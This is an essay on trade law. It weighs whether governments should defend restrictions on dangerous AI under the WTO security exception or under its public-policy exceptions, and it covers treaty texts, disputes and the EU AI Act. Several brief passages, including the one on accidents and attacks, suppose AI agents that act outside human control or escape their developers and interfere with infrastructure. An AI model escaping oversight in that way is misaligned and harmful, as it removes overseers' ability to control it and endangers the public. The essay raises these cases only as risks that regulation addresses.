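# Should advanced AI safety be framed as national security or as public policy in trade law?

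## What trade rules ask of AI measures, and the two kinds of exception

Trade agreements are treaties in which governments promise to keep their markets open to one another and to treat one another's goods and services fairly. The largest set belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which began work in 1995. A government that restricts trade in dangerous AI may break one of these promises and need a legal excuse, and most agreements provide two kinds. A security exception excuses measures that a state considers necessary for its essential security interests, and leaves much of that judgment to the state. Public-policy exceptions, which lawyers call general exceptions, excuse measures that serve listed aims such as health or public order, but the state has to convince a panel (the trade experts who decide a single dispute) that the measure is necessary. A government defending an AI safety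 rule therefore has to decide whether to present it as national security or as ordinary public policy. The choice affects how much authority it keeps over dangerous AI and what it gives up in return.

"Dangerous" has a fairly narrow meaning here: the AI system can give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, or can act outside human control. Governments can respond to such a system in many ways, but four measures bring out most of the legal problems:

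- An export control: a government requires a licence before a company ships AI chips abroad, sends a foreign buyer a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model), or lets foreign customers use the model online.
- Compulsory safety testing: no developer may sell a model until a state laboratory has checked how much it helps a user make a biological weapon.
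- A ban: a government forbids companies on its territory to offer a foreign model that it judges dangerous.
- Trade limits on outsiders: states that have signed an AI safety agreement refuse to sell chips to countries that have not.

*Trading Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a chapter in a book on AI and economic law, treats national AI rules as non-tariff measures, meaning rules other than customs duties that determine whether a foreign product reaches a market. It also predicted that entanglement with national security would be hard to avoid because AI has both civilian and military uses.

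### What the four measures could break

Most of the relevant commitments are in two WTO treaties, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which covers services.

The oldest promise is to treat trading partners equally, which is called most-favoured-nation treatment. Under Article I, as printed in GATT's *The Text of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (1986), a state that gives an advantage to a product "originating in or destined for any other country" must immediately and unconditionally extend it to the like product of every other member. The words "destined for" matter for AI because they bring exports under the rule. A licensing scheme that approves chip exports to allies and refuses them to rivals treats identical chips differently depending on their destination. Limiting trade with countries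 outside an AI safety agreement also discriminates by country, and does so by design. The GATS has a matching rule, which UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, counts among the few obligations that apply to every measure affecting trade in services.

Article XI of the GATT also generally prohibits import and export bans on goods. WTO's *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, an introduction by the organisation's staff, lists this among the treaty's core principles, explaining that states may protect their industries only with tariffs, apart from defined exceptions. A 1947 draft of a wider trade charter, in a copy at the National Library of New Zealand, has an article with the same title that covers restrictions "whether made effective through quotas, import, or export licences or other measures". A licence requirement that stops AI chips from leaving the country is close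 to a clear-cut breach. Article XI does not cover duties and taxes, so as far as this article goes, a government could still tax chip exports heavily.

Compulsory testing is subject to a different obligation, national treatment, which requires equal treatment of foreign and domestic suppliers. A state must treat foreign goods no less favourably than like domestic goods in every law that affects their sale. Article XVII of the GATS applies the same rule to services, in the sectors where a state has agreed to it. Under the GATS text, in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, even identical treatment counts as less favourable if it shifts the conditions of competition towards domestic suppliers. A test that every model above a certain size must pass is therefore open to challenge if the threshold happens to catch only foreign models.

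Much then depends on the meaning of "like". If a model with a dangerous capability is not "like" a harmless one, a state can treat it worse without any breach. In 2001 the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing appeal court, counted the toxicity of asbestos fibres as evidence that they were not like their safer substitutes. It is an open question how far this reasoning applies to AI models, whose dangers are much harder to measure than a carcinogen's.

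If the tested model counts as a good, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade also applies to compulsory product standards and related testing. A state may find that neither exception helps it there. Van den Bossche and Akpofure (2020), in *The Use and Abuse of the National Security Exception*, point out that most WTO agreements on goods contain no security exception. It is unsettled whether a state can rely on the GATT's security exception under those agreements, but they think the Appellate Body's rulings on public-policy exceptions suggest that it cannot. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade includes a necessity standard in the obligation itself. A product rule may not restrict trade more than a legitimate objective requires, and the listed objectives include both national security and human health and safety. A state may therefore gain very little by calling the aim of a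 testing regime on goods "security".

The rules for services differ because most of the obligations are optional. UNCTAD explains that market access and national treatment bind a state only in the sectors listed in its schedule of commitments. Where a state has committed itself fully, Article XVI rules out six kinds of limit, including caps on the number of suppliers and on total output. In 2005, in a case that Antigua and Barbuda brought against US restrictions on online gambling, the Appellate Body held that a complete ban amounts to a quota of zero. So a state that has opened the relevant sector breaches its commitment when it bans a foreign chatbot. Which sector covers a chatbot is open to argument, since most schedules date from the 1990s.

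A state can also withdraw a services commitment it regrets. The GATS allows this once the commitment has been in force for three years, if the state gives three months' notice and compensates the members that lose by the change. If they cannot agree on compensation, the affected members can go to arbitration, and if the state ignores the arbitrators, those members can withdraw equivalent benefits. This process is slow and reduces trade, but the state does not have to prove that anything is dangerous.

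Newer agreements limit governments' power to demand source code, a commitment the WTO treaties lack. Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) bars each government from demanding the source code of another party's software, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of import, sale or use. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, a Pacific Rim trade pact, has a narrower version limited to mass-market software. How much these clauses restrict compulsory testing depends on what the tester asks for. A laboratory needs no source code to send a model prompts and study the answers, but it does if it wants to read the training code. It is unclear whether "source code" covers a model's weights, which are numbers rather than instructions written by a programmer. The USMCA lets a regulator obtain code for a "specific investigation,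 inspection, examination", which fits an inquiry into one suspect model better than a standing rule that every model must be opened before sale. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a source-code rule in the WTO's e-commerce talks, on the ground that Congress needed room to regulate.

### Goods, services, and measures that break nothing

Chips are goods. Online access to a model looks like a service, because the developer's computers process the customer's questions. Weights are harder to classify, because a buyer can receive them on a physical drive or as a download and then run the model without the developer. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, describes the classification as a strategic choice, because it decides which treaty applies and so which national rules are permissible. It rejects a general "goods" label and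 works from the GATS instead.

WTO members have never settled the matter. For more than two decades they avoided part of it with a moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions. The moratorium has since lapsed, and Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported in October 2026 that two days of talks had produced no decision on it. The stakes are rising as digital trade grows. Simulations in the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* project that AI will increase trade in digitally deliverable services, including AI services, by about 42 per cent by 2040.

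Whether a model is classified as a good or a service matters most for export controls, because the GATS has no counterpart to Article XI. GATS rules on market access and national treatment protect foreign suppliers who want to sell into a state's market, but do little for foreign customers who want to buy from it. A government that orders its own developer to cut off users abroad therefore clearly breaches its obligations if the model is a good, but may not if it is a service. A foreign firm that builds its own service on the model could still complain that the order puts it behind competitors from a favoured country, but this claim about equal treatment of trading partners would be harder to make than a challenge to a chip export ban.

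A measure needs an exception only if it breaks a commitment. WTO's *Article XX General Exceptions*, an official digest of early rulings under the GATT, quotes a 1991 panel whose report members never adopted. The panel described the public-policy exceptions as limited and conditional, and said that panels consider them only if a government invokes them. It also accepted that a government may plead an exception in the alternative without admitting a breach. A government can therefore argue first that there is no breach, which requires no proof of danger, and rely on an exception if that argument fails.

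Some AI measures will break no trade rule and so need no exception. A state that has made no services commitment in the relevant sector can demand safety tests of foreign online models, provided it treats all trading partners alike. A government can also refuse to buy a foreign model for its own offices without breaching the national-treatment rules, because both treaties exempt purchases for governmental use. States that have joined the WTO's separate procurement agreement have further duties. Another government can still bring a non-violation complaint, which seeks compensation because a measure upset expected trade benefits, whether or not it broke a rule.

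### The wording of the two exceptions

When there is a breach, how much a government has to prove depends on the treaty text. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025), a set of teaching materials, reproduces the security exceptions from the GATT (Article XXI), the GATS (Article XIV *bis*) and TRIPS, the WTO's intellectual-property treaty (Article 73). The three are nearly the same. They compare with the public-policy exceptions as follows.

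| | Security exception (GATT XXI, GATS XIV *bis*) | Public-policy exceptions (GATT XX, GATS XIV) |
|---|---|---|
| Core wording | Any action which the state "considers necessary" | Measures "necessary" to the aim |
| Aim | "Essential security interests", with no definition | Public morals; human, animal or plant life or health; compliance with laws that are themselves consistent with the treaty. The GATS adds public order |
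| Listed circumstances | Fissionable materials; arms and military supply; war or other emergency in international relations | None |
| Opening condition | None | No arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination; no disguised restriction on trade |
| Information | The state may withhold what it considers sensitive | No such right |
| Reporting | The GATS requires members to inform its council of the measure "to the fullest extent possible" | No such duty |

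The security exception includes the words "which it considers", which leave the judgment of necessity to the state. The public-policy exceptions use "necessary" without those words, so a panel decides whether a measure is necessary. Lawyers call a clause self-judging when the state that takes the measure also decides whether it meets the clause's terms. The argument over the security exception is about how much "which it considers" leaves to the state.

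Four governments read the clause differently in the first WTO case on it, which Ukraine brought against Russia's limits on transit through Russian territory. Russia argued that the words "it considers" cover the whole clause. On this view, a state decides what its security interests are, what they require, and whether an emergency exists, and a panel can only note that the state has invoked the clause. The European Union argued that the words apply only to "necessary", so a panel can fully review whether there is a war or emergency, and can also ask whether the state could plausibly have thought the measure necessary. Ukraine accepted that a state chooses its own protective action but denied that it has total discretion, because the clause's list of separate circumstances would then have no purpose. China accepted review, urged the panel to exercise "extreme caution", and relied on the duty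 of good faith to prevent abuse. Panels have since rejected Russia's reading.

Ukraine's argument about the list seems the strongest of these on the text alone. If a state could decide every element for itself, the drafters would have had no reason to mention fissionable materials or arms. The list matters a good deal for AI, because a model that helps an amateur make a pathogen is neither an arms shipment nor, on its face, an emergency between states. The services version is even narrower, since it covers services that provision a military establishment but has no general clause on traffic in arms. All three treaties also excuse action that a state takes to meet its obligations under the United Nations Charter, so a state carrying out a binding Security Council resolution on AI would not need to rely on the list.

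The public-policy exceptions set no such threshold of circumstance, but they are harder to satisfy in every other respect. Early panels placed the burden of proof on the state invoking them, as in the rulings against Canada in 1984 and the United States in 1989 that the digest quotes. The permitted aims are also narrower than they first appear. "Public order" is available only for services, and a footnote limits it to a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to "one of the fundamental interests of society". A model that could help disable a power grid would presumably meet that standard, but one that produces offensive text probably would not. Ukraine used the footnote's wording in its own case to argue that a security emergency must also involve such a threat. The services exception mentions "safety" only among the laws with which a state may enforce compliance, and those laws must not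 themselves breach the treaty, so the provision cannot justify a safety law that discriminates.

The drafters added the opening condition in London in 1946, after the Dutch and Belgo-Luxembourg delegations complained that governments were misusing health clauses to protect their own producers. It concerns how a state applies a measure, as a 1983 panel noted, so a well-written law can still fail if officials enforce it against one country's firms and excuse another's.

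The order of the steps differs too. Suppose a state has banned a foreign model because it helps users plan cyberattacks, and the ban breaks a market-access promise. If the state pleads security, a panel on the European reading asks whether the ban falls within a listed circumstance, which would have to be an emergency in international relations, and then looks lightly at whether the state could believe the ban necessary. If the state pleads public order, the panel starts with the seriousness of the threat, then considers necessity, weighing the ban against less restrictive measures such as testing or monitoring. Last, it turns to the opening condition and asks whether equally capable domestic models are still on sale. The security exception has no equivalent question, and this may be the most uncomfortable one for a government with a large AI industry.

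The right to withhold information is available whichever exception a state relies on. In the GATT it applies to "this Agreement" as a whole, so a state that defends a ban on health grounds could still keep classified test results from the panel. But it would then have to meet its burden of proof without its best evidence.

Regional agreements mostly copy these texts. Van den Bossche and Akpofure count 291 that contain a security exception. They note important differences in some, such as the clause in the agreement between the United States and South Korea, which may exclude review altogether. The USMCA's clause keeps "considers necessary" but drops the list of circumstances, so a government that breaks the source-code promise has a much easier defence than it would at the WTO.

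### How a dispute runs, and where it now stops

Only governments can bring WTO disputes, so an AI company that objects to a measure must persuade its government to bring one. The government first requests consultations. If they fail, it asks the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit, to set up a panel. The respondent can block the first request for a panel, but only a consensus of members can stop a second. For example, Brazil and the United States held consultations on 25 September 2026 about extra US duties. Brazil made its first panel request on 24 November, and the United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

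The panel hears both sides and issues a report. Adoption is almost automatic because members adopt the report unless they all agree to reject it, a rule called negative consensus. *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), from the US trade office (USTR), describes the usual terms, under which negative consensus applies "unless either party were to appeal the panel report first". Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration in the WTO* (2020) explains that members do not adopt a report while an appeal is pending, and that three members of the Appellate Body would normally hear the appeal.

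The Appellate Body has no members. The United States has refused for years to agree to new appointments, and in December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, which left too few to hear a case. A government that loses before a panel can now keep the report from becoming binding by appealing it, which trade lawyers call an appeal into the void. Saudi Arabia did this in 2020, after a panel ruled on its use of the security exception in the intellectual-property treaty. Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that the United States did the same on 24 February 2026, appealing a ruling on its Inflation Reduction Act tax credits at the same meeting where it blocked appointments for the 95th time.

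The United States blocked the selection of Appellate Body members for the hundredth time in September 2026 (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*) and for the 102nd on 24 November, rejecting a proposal from 132 members. It argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the body to stay out of action for years.

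Some members have set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which dates from 2020. Participants agree that appeals in disputes between them go to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten, and that the result is binding. Pauwelyn (2023), in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*, describes how the process works after its first award, issued in December 2022. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026) reported that the arrangement had 62 members, accounting for 60.4 per cent of world trade.

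For AI, which members take part matters more than the headline share. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists China, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. The United States, South Korea and Taiwan, whose firms design or make most of the advanced AI chips, are not listed. If China challenged a Dutch or Japanese control on chip-making equipment, it could obtain a binding ruling. If it challenged an American control on the chips themselves, the United States could lose before the panel, appeal, and keep the control in place.

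A complainant still has some recourse. A panel's findings become public even when members never adopt them, and later panels draw on the reasoning. The European Union passed a regulation in 2021 that lets it retaliate against a government that appeals into the void. Regional agreements have their own panels, which the deadlock in Geneva does not affect. WTO members are also discussing changes to the system, and an information session on 27 October 2026 dealt partly with making panel reports final. If they agreed to that, a losing government could no longer block a ruling by appealing, and its choice of exception would matter much more.

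## The case for treating AI safety as national security

Governments that prefer the security exception argue that they are the ones held responsible when security fails. If a terrorist uses an AI system to shut down a power grid or build a pathogen, voters will blame their government, not the three trade experts who told it to lift its controls. The United States has pressed this argument at the WTO harder than any other member, mostly over steel, aluminium and goods from Hong Kong, but the reasoning applies fairly directly to AI.

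### Why a panel should stay out

In a December 2025 paper on WTO reform, the United States argued that a state's security interests, whether those interests are essential, and what it considers necessary to protect them are all "subjective assessments" that only the state can make for its society (USTR, 2025). Some members had compared the right to make these judgments with the way countries declare themselves "developing" to get special treatment. USTR replied that development can be measured and has been for a long time.

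A laboratory can measure, at least roughly, how much an AI model helps a novice with a dangerous task, but no test can settle how much of that risk a country should accept. The case for treating AI safety as national security is therefore strong for the decision to act and weaker for the factual finding behind it, which an outsider could in principle check.

Secrecy is a more practical concern. To convince a panel that a model is dangerous, a government might have to hand over the prompts that produced the dangerous answers, or an intelligence report on who is trying to steal the weights. An attacker could reuse the prompts, and a rival could learn from the report what the government knows. Panels can adopt special procedures for confidential material, but the opposing government's lawyers would still see it. USTR similarly thinks an organisation of 166 members should not discuss economic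 security, because the subject requires trust and shared interests. A state that withholds these secrets has less evidence to prove its case under the public-policy exceptions, whereas on the American reading of the security exception it does not have to prove its case at all.

Supporters also want governments to be able to act before anyone is hurt. In January 2023 the US ambassador to the WTO, María Pagán, objected that panels would let a state protect itself only after irreparable damage. She said governments "must anticipate – not react to" security threats (USTR, *Statements by the United States at the Meeting of the WTO*, 2023). The same concern applies to AI because no government can recall a model's weights once someone has copied them, so an export control imposed after the first attack would come too late.

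The advantage of the security exception is that a government may need less evidence to defend its measure. A forecast too weak to show necessity may be enough for a panel that asks only whether the government could plausibly have believed it. This matters most for dangers that tests measure badly, such as a system acting outside human control. The security exception doesn't let a government act faster, because trade law doesn't require a state to ask permission first. A government can ban a model immediately and plead either exception two years later, and it would rarely owe anything for the time in between because WTO remedies generally look forward.

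The next argument is that rulings on security achieve nothing. In *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform*, a paper sent to WTO members in March 2026, the US government calls such litigation "futile" because no state would or should withdraw a measure that it considers necessary for its security. US conduct supports this prediction. In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against US metal tariffs and a US rule on labelling goods from Hong Kong. In *WTO reform should include clarification of national security exception, U.S. says*, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that Washington had already said it would not comply, and that its appeal prevented the complainants from seeking authority to retaliate.

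That is evidence about one very large economy, and a government whose exporters depend more on foreign markets has better reasons to comply. Even if states won't withdraw their measures, it doesn't follow that the countries they hurt should get nothing. A state that loses a case can already keep its measure and accept retaliation, so in practice putting security beyond review stops the other side from retaliating lawfully. The Biden administration accepted that those countries should have a remedy, and in December 2024 it proposed compensation claims.

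Some AI capabilities resemble weapons. A model that finds and exploits software flaws does the work of a team of attackers, and one that helps a user make a pathogen supplies expertise that used to be scarce. The GATT lets states exempt uranium and arms from ordinary trade rules without showing that a milder restriction would have failed, and supporters of the security framing see no reason to treat model weights differently. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat the security of leading AI laboratories as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies. By then, the US government had issued its June 2026 order on two Anthropic models.

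The comparison to weapons is limited because the same model weights that help someone plan an intrusion also help a hospital patch its software, and almost all use of a general model is harmless. The comparison is a good argument for controlling particular capabilities, or who can access them, but a much weaker one for controlling trade in AI as a whole.

### The American reading, under both parties

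The United States regards the exception as wholly self-judging. It told the panels in the metals cases that everything after the words "which it considers" forms a single clause, so those words also govern the list of circumstances. On this reading, a government must believe that one of the circumstances exists, but a panel cannot check. Ukraine objected that the list would then have no purpose. The United States can answer that the list tells a government what it has to believe before it invokes the exception. This answer is coherent, but the limit is weak if each government alone decides whether it has met it. The law firm Akin Gump notes in *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* that most other members, and every panel to consider the question, have disagreed with the American reading.

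The US position has barely changed between administrations. In November 2017, under the first Trump administration, the United States opposed Qatar's request for a panel on trade restrictions by the United Arab Emirates. *U.S. Statements at the November 22, 2017, DSB Meeting* (2017) states that security is political and that every member decides for itself. Pagán, speaking for the Biden administration in 2023, ruled out handing decisions about American security to WTO panels. She also announced that the United States would ask members for an authoritative interpretation, a formal statement by the membership of what a treaty clause means. The second Trump administration took up the same request, and Shaw (2026), in written testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, described the administration's package as reasserting that the security exception "was always intended to be self-judging".

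The detailed version came on 23 March 2026, on the eve of the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. The United States asked members to adopt an interpretation of the security exceptions in the GATT, the GATS and the intellectual-property treaty. It has two parts:

- Each state would determine for itself whether its action is necessary to protect its essential security interests, and also whether one of the listed circumstances is present.
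- When a state invokes the exception, the panel would not review the claim. Its report would only "note the invocation".

If China challenged an American licensing rule for AI chips under this interpretation, it could still obtain a panel. But once the United States invoked the exception, the panel would only write a report recording that it had done so. The panel would not decide whether a dangerous model counts as an emergency in international relations, which is a hard question today. It would treat a safety test required only of foreign models the same way, if the government called the test a security measure.

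According to IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*, the Biden text paired the interpretation with compensation claims, while the March 2026 text does not mention them. The post raises the question of whether the Trump administration still accepts that remedy.

Adopting the interpretation would be difficult. Under the WTO's founding agreement, three quarters of the members (125 of 166) must approve it, and in practice members decide by consensus. They adopted no interpretation under this procedure in the organisation's first thirty years. The same provision forbids using an interpretation to get around the stricter rules for amending a treaty, and opponents could well argue that ending review is an amendment.

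### Yaoundé and after

Ministers met from 26 to 29 March, and no text they came close to adopting addressed the American request. *Trade: MC14 ends with no outcomes on key issues* (Kanth, 2026) prints the draft declaration on reform in full. The declaration lists decision-making, development, fair competition and "foundational issues" as subjects for later work, but does not mention the security exception. Members did not reach consensus on the draft, mainly because they disagreed over customs duties on electronic transmissions. In a summary reprinted in *MC14 Reactions* (2026), the conference chair recommended that members adopt the draft in May.

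Espen Barth Eide, the Norwegian foreign minister who led the WTO reform discussions among ministers, reported that growing use of the security exception had helped to weaken trust in the system. He said that Articles XX and XXI of the GATT "require clarification, given their increased invocation", and that several members wanted a good-faith effort to settle what the two articles cover. *WTO: Facilitator concedes reform push was evident amid MC14 failure* (Kanth, 2026) quotes these passages, along with complaints from trade envoys that Eide never said how many members held each view.

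The United States had also asked for clarification, but of a nearly opposite kind. Members who want to settle what falls outside the exception assume that someone other than the invoking state can judge that. Some were openly hostile. At a General Council meeting earlier in March, Brazil argued that major economies' use of the exception disrupts trade far more than developing countries' special treatment does, according to delegates quoted in Third World Economics' *WTO reform talks deadlocked ahead of MC14* (2026). The EU was milder, accepting in its January 2026 reform paper that a new system should be flexible enough for different "security preferences", within a stable framework of rules.

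The May meeting of the General Council, where ambassadors act for the whole WTO membership, made no progress on the reform package. In the statements collected in *WTO General Council Meeting* (Barloon, 2026), the US ambassador rejected the draft work programme as "an exercise in burying our heads in the sand" and did not raise the security exception. Members then began new talks coordinated by four ambassadors. In July, members had time to hear only the American submission on foundational issues, and Kanth (2026) reports in *WTO: Large divergences mark foundational issues* that the presentation dealt with equal treatment of trading partners. The United States returned to equal treatment at the General Council of 5–6 October, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). The WTO (2026) summary of October's reform talks lists seven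 sets of proposals on foundational issues and does not mention security.

Members have neither accepted nor rejected the interpretation, and there is no public sign that they have debated its wording. They plan another review session on 9 December and a last General Council meeting later that month, but the next ministerial conference is not due until 2028. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) suggests that they may only be keeping the conversation going until the politics change.

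The American campaign on equal treatment could matter more for AI in the meantime. The United States wants members to consider making the equal-treatment duty conditional, for example on how open a partner's market is. If they agreed, a government could license chips to some countries and refuse others without breaching that duty, so it would not need an exception to justify the difference in treatment. The separate ban on export restrictions would still apply.

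### Agreements that drop the list

Some governments have already agreed in regional trade pacts to much of what the United States wants at the WTO. Article 32.2 of the USMCA and Article 29.2 of the CPTPP, the Pacific Rim pact, are nearly identical. Each lets a party withhold information if it determines that disclosure would be contrary to its essential security interests, and apply measures "that it considers necessary" to protect those interests or to meet its obligations to maintain international peace and security. Neither clause mentions fissionable materials, arms, war or emergencies.

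The USMCA removes the hardest step in defending an AI ban on security grounds, which is fitting the ban into one of the circumstances listed in the WTO's security exception. If Mexico banned a Canadian chatbot because it gives any user detailed help with nerve agents, it would struggle to do this at the WTO. Under the USMCA, it would only have to consider the ban necessary for its essential security. It is an open question whether a panel could still ask if Mexico was acting in good faith.

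The added freedom is smaller than it looks, because each clause excuses only breaches of its own agreement. Both pacts let the complaining government choose where to sue when a measure also breaks WTO rules. Canada would presumably choose the WTO, where the list applies. The broad clause therefore matters mainly for promises that exist only in the regional agreement, such as the ban on demanding source code.

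Neither pact includes both the United States and China. The clauses are most generous between friendly countries, whose governments are least likely to need them.

Other agreements go further in some respects:

- A footnote in the agreement between the United States and South Korea provides that if a party invokes the security clause, the panel "shall find that the exception applies". This is slightly stronger than the March 2026 proposal, under which a panel would merely note the claim.
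- The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which includes China, Japan and South Korea, keeps a list but lengthens it. Its list covers the protection of power, water and communications infrastructure, which would suit a model that is good at cyberattacks. In its rules on cross-border data, it also says that other parties may not dispute measures that a state considers necessary for its essential security.

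The United States cites agreements of this kind as proof of a shared understanding that security decisions belong to governments, "even when those Members are close political or security allies". But the same texts can support the opposite conclusion. Some negotiators dropped the list and some expressly ruled out review, which suggests that the GATT, whose drafters did neither, keeps both. This second reading seems clearly better for the list. The evidence on review is more mixed, because the Korean footnote opens with "for greater certainty", as if its drafters thought they were only confirming what the clause already meant.

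### When rivals use the same right

If every state may restrict trade for national security without review by a panel, a rival's restrictions are protected too. Since 2023, China has cited national security in requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. If no panel may review American controls on chips, none may review these Chinese controls either. Any government could also shield its own AI companies by banning American models as a security threat, and the United States would have no legal way to challenge the ban.

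The United States replies, first, by accepting that other governments have the same right to invoke national security without review. When Ukraine sued Russia over transit restrictions, the United States told the panel that it could not review Russia's national security claim, although it opposed Russia's conduct towards Ukraine. It took the same position in support of the United Arab Emirates in 2017. It would probably not have supported Russia on this point if it wanted the right only for itself.

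On 27 January 2023 the United States backed the European Union's request for a panel on China's restrictions against Lithuania, calling them "coercive economic measures". Later in the same meeting it told China that panels have no authority over security matters. The two positions are consistent only if China does not plead security in the Lithuanian case, because on the American view such a plea would oblige the panel to stop.

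The second part of the reply is that review would not help, because a rival that considers a restriction vital will keep it whatever a panel decides, as the United States did with its metal tariffs. A state that gives up review therefore loses little. It can still bargain, find other suppliers or restrict trade in return. USTR argued in 2023 that the WTO was designed to let states rebalance trade without a ruling on anyone's security.

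This reply is convincing for the United States and China, which can hurt each other enough to make bargaining work. It is much less convincing for a country like Lithuania, which has little to threaten China with and might only be able to apply pressure through a public ruling. Most countries are in Lithuania's position on AI, since they neither make advanced chips nor train leading models. They would gain the right to ban a foreign model without explanation, but lose any legal way to contest a decision by the United States or China to cut them off.

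## The case for treating AI safety as public policy

Governments already regulate many dangerous products without treating them as threats from abroad. They require tests on medicines, lifts and children's toys, hold local and foreign makers to the same standard, and publish their reasons. Supporters of the public-policy framing want governments to regulate dangerous AI in the same way. Under this framing, when a larger country bans a small country's product or cuts off its supply, the small country can demand a reason and ask a panel to check it, which the security framing does not allow.

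### Rules that need no excuse

The most useful argument for treating AI safety as public policy is that a general safety rule seldom needs an exception from trade obligations. Suppose the EU requires every developer whose model passes a certain size to test whether it helps users make biological weapons. The rule treats American and Chinese developers alike, so it respects the duty of equal treatment between trading partners. It treats French developers the same way, so on its face it also satisfies national treatment. It sets no quota, so it respects market-access promises. If the model is a good and customs officers stop an untested copy at the border, that stop counts as part of the domestic rule under a note to the GATT's national-treatment article, so the prohibition on import bans doesn't apply.

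A government whose AI safety rule breaks no trade commitment can keep its test results secret, because nobody has the right to a justification for the rule.

Treating AI safety as public policy works less well for product rules under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, because the agreement has a built-in necessity standard. But the complaining government has to show that a rule restricts trade more than necessary, and a rule that follows an international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle. Azevedo (2025) discusses international standards as one way the agreement could reduce fragmentation between national AI rules. However, existing standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 mostly concern how a company manages AI, and contain little that would help a government measure how much an AI system could assist someone in making nerve agents.

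Bans are more exposed than tests, because the 2005 gambling ruling applies even when a government bans its own firms' services too.

A law with neutral wording can also discriminate. In 2012 the Appellate Body ruled against a US law that banned flavoured cigarettes to protect young people's health. The law covered clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but exempted menthol ones, which American firms mostly made. An AI rule would have the same problem if it banned models that help with hacking but exempted equally capable models from domestic firms.

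None of this helps with export controls or with trade limits on countries outside an AI safety agreement, since neither treats everyone alike.

### Accidents, attacks and the missing enemy

When a government needs an exception, supporters argue that the public-policy aims fit the dangers of AI better than a list of wars and weapons. "Life or health" covers a terrorist who uses a chatbot to make a pathogen, a faulty medical system that kills patients, and an AI agent that escapes its developers' control and interferes with a water supply, whether or not anyone intended the harm. The security exception's emergency clause requires a government to connect the danger to its relations with other states, but an escaped agent may not be acting for any state.

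Treating AI safety as public policy also lets governments restrict a model without accusing the country it comes from. If a model from an allied country turned out to be dangerous, a ban on security grounds would imply that the ally's product was part of an international emergency, whereas a safety regulator can say that the model failed a test. Italy's data protection authority has acted in roughly this way on privacy grounds. It restricted the American service ChatGPT in March 2023, let it return about a month later after OpenAI made changes, and blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. It applied the same body of law to both without having to call either country a threat.

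The remedy in that privacy example was fairly easy because a company can rewrite a privacy notice. Removing a dangerous capability from a model is harder.

### How the EU AI Act works

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the largest example of this approach. Sekine explains in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* that much of it closely follows product safety law. The Act bans a few practices and regulates "high-risk" systems. These include any AI that serves as a safety component of a product, such as a lift, toy or medical device, that already needs an independent check under EU law. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and affix the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules. Importers and distributors also have duties.

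A separate chapter of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks, and sets stricter duties for those with "systemic risk". The definition refers to high-impact capabilities and their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission but can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

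A provider of a model with systemic risk has four further duties:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders.

The Act does not require the Commission's approval or testing by a state laboratory before a model's release. That makes it milder than the compulsory testing among the four example measures, and harder to attack as a barrier to trade. The Commission can still inspect a model, demanding its source code if necessary, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The USMCA and the Pacific pact do not bind the EU, but its agreements with Japan and the United Kingdom contain source-code clauses, and the EU would have to rely on their exceptions to demand the code.

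Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice, whose safety chapter lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The first two mainly concern hostile users, but loss of control does not, and manipulation need not. A law written in terms of safety therefore already covers most of what governments would call a security threat.

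### Why the Act is not a security law

The EU AI Act's main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that its internal market works. If each of the 27 member states wrote its own AI rules, a developer selling in all of them would face 27 sets of rules. A second legal basis, on data protection, supports some of the Act's limits on biometric identification.

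The EU AI Act excludes AI systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU had little choice, because its treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The Act is therefore not evidence that 27 governments weighed the two framings and preferred public policy.

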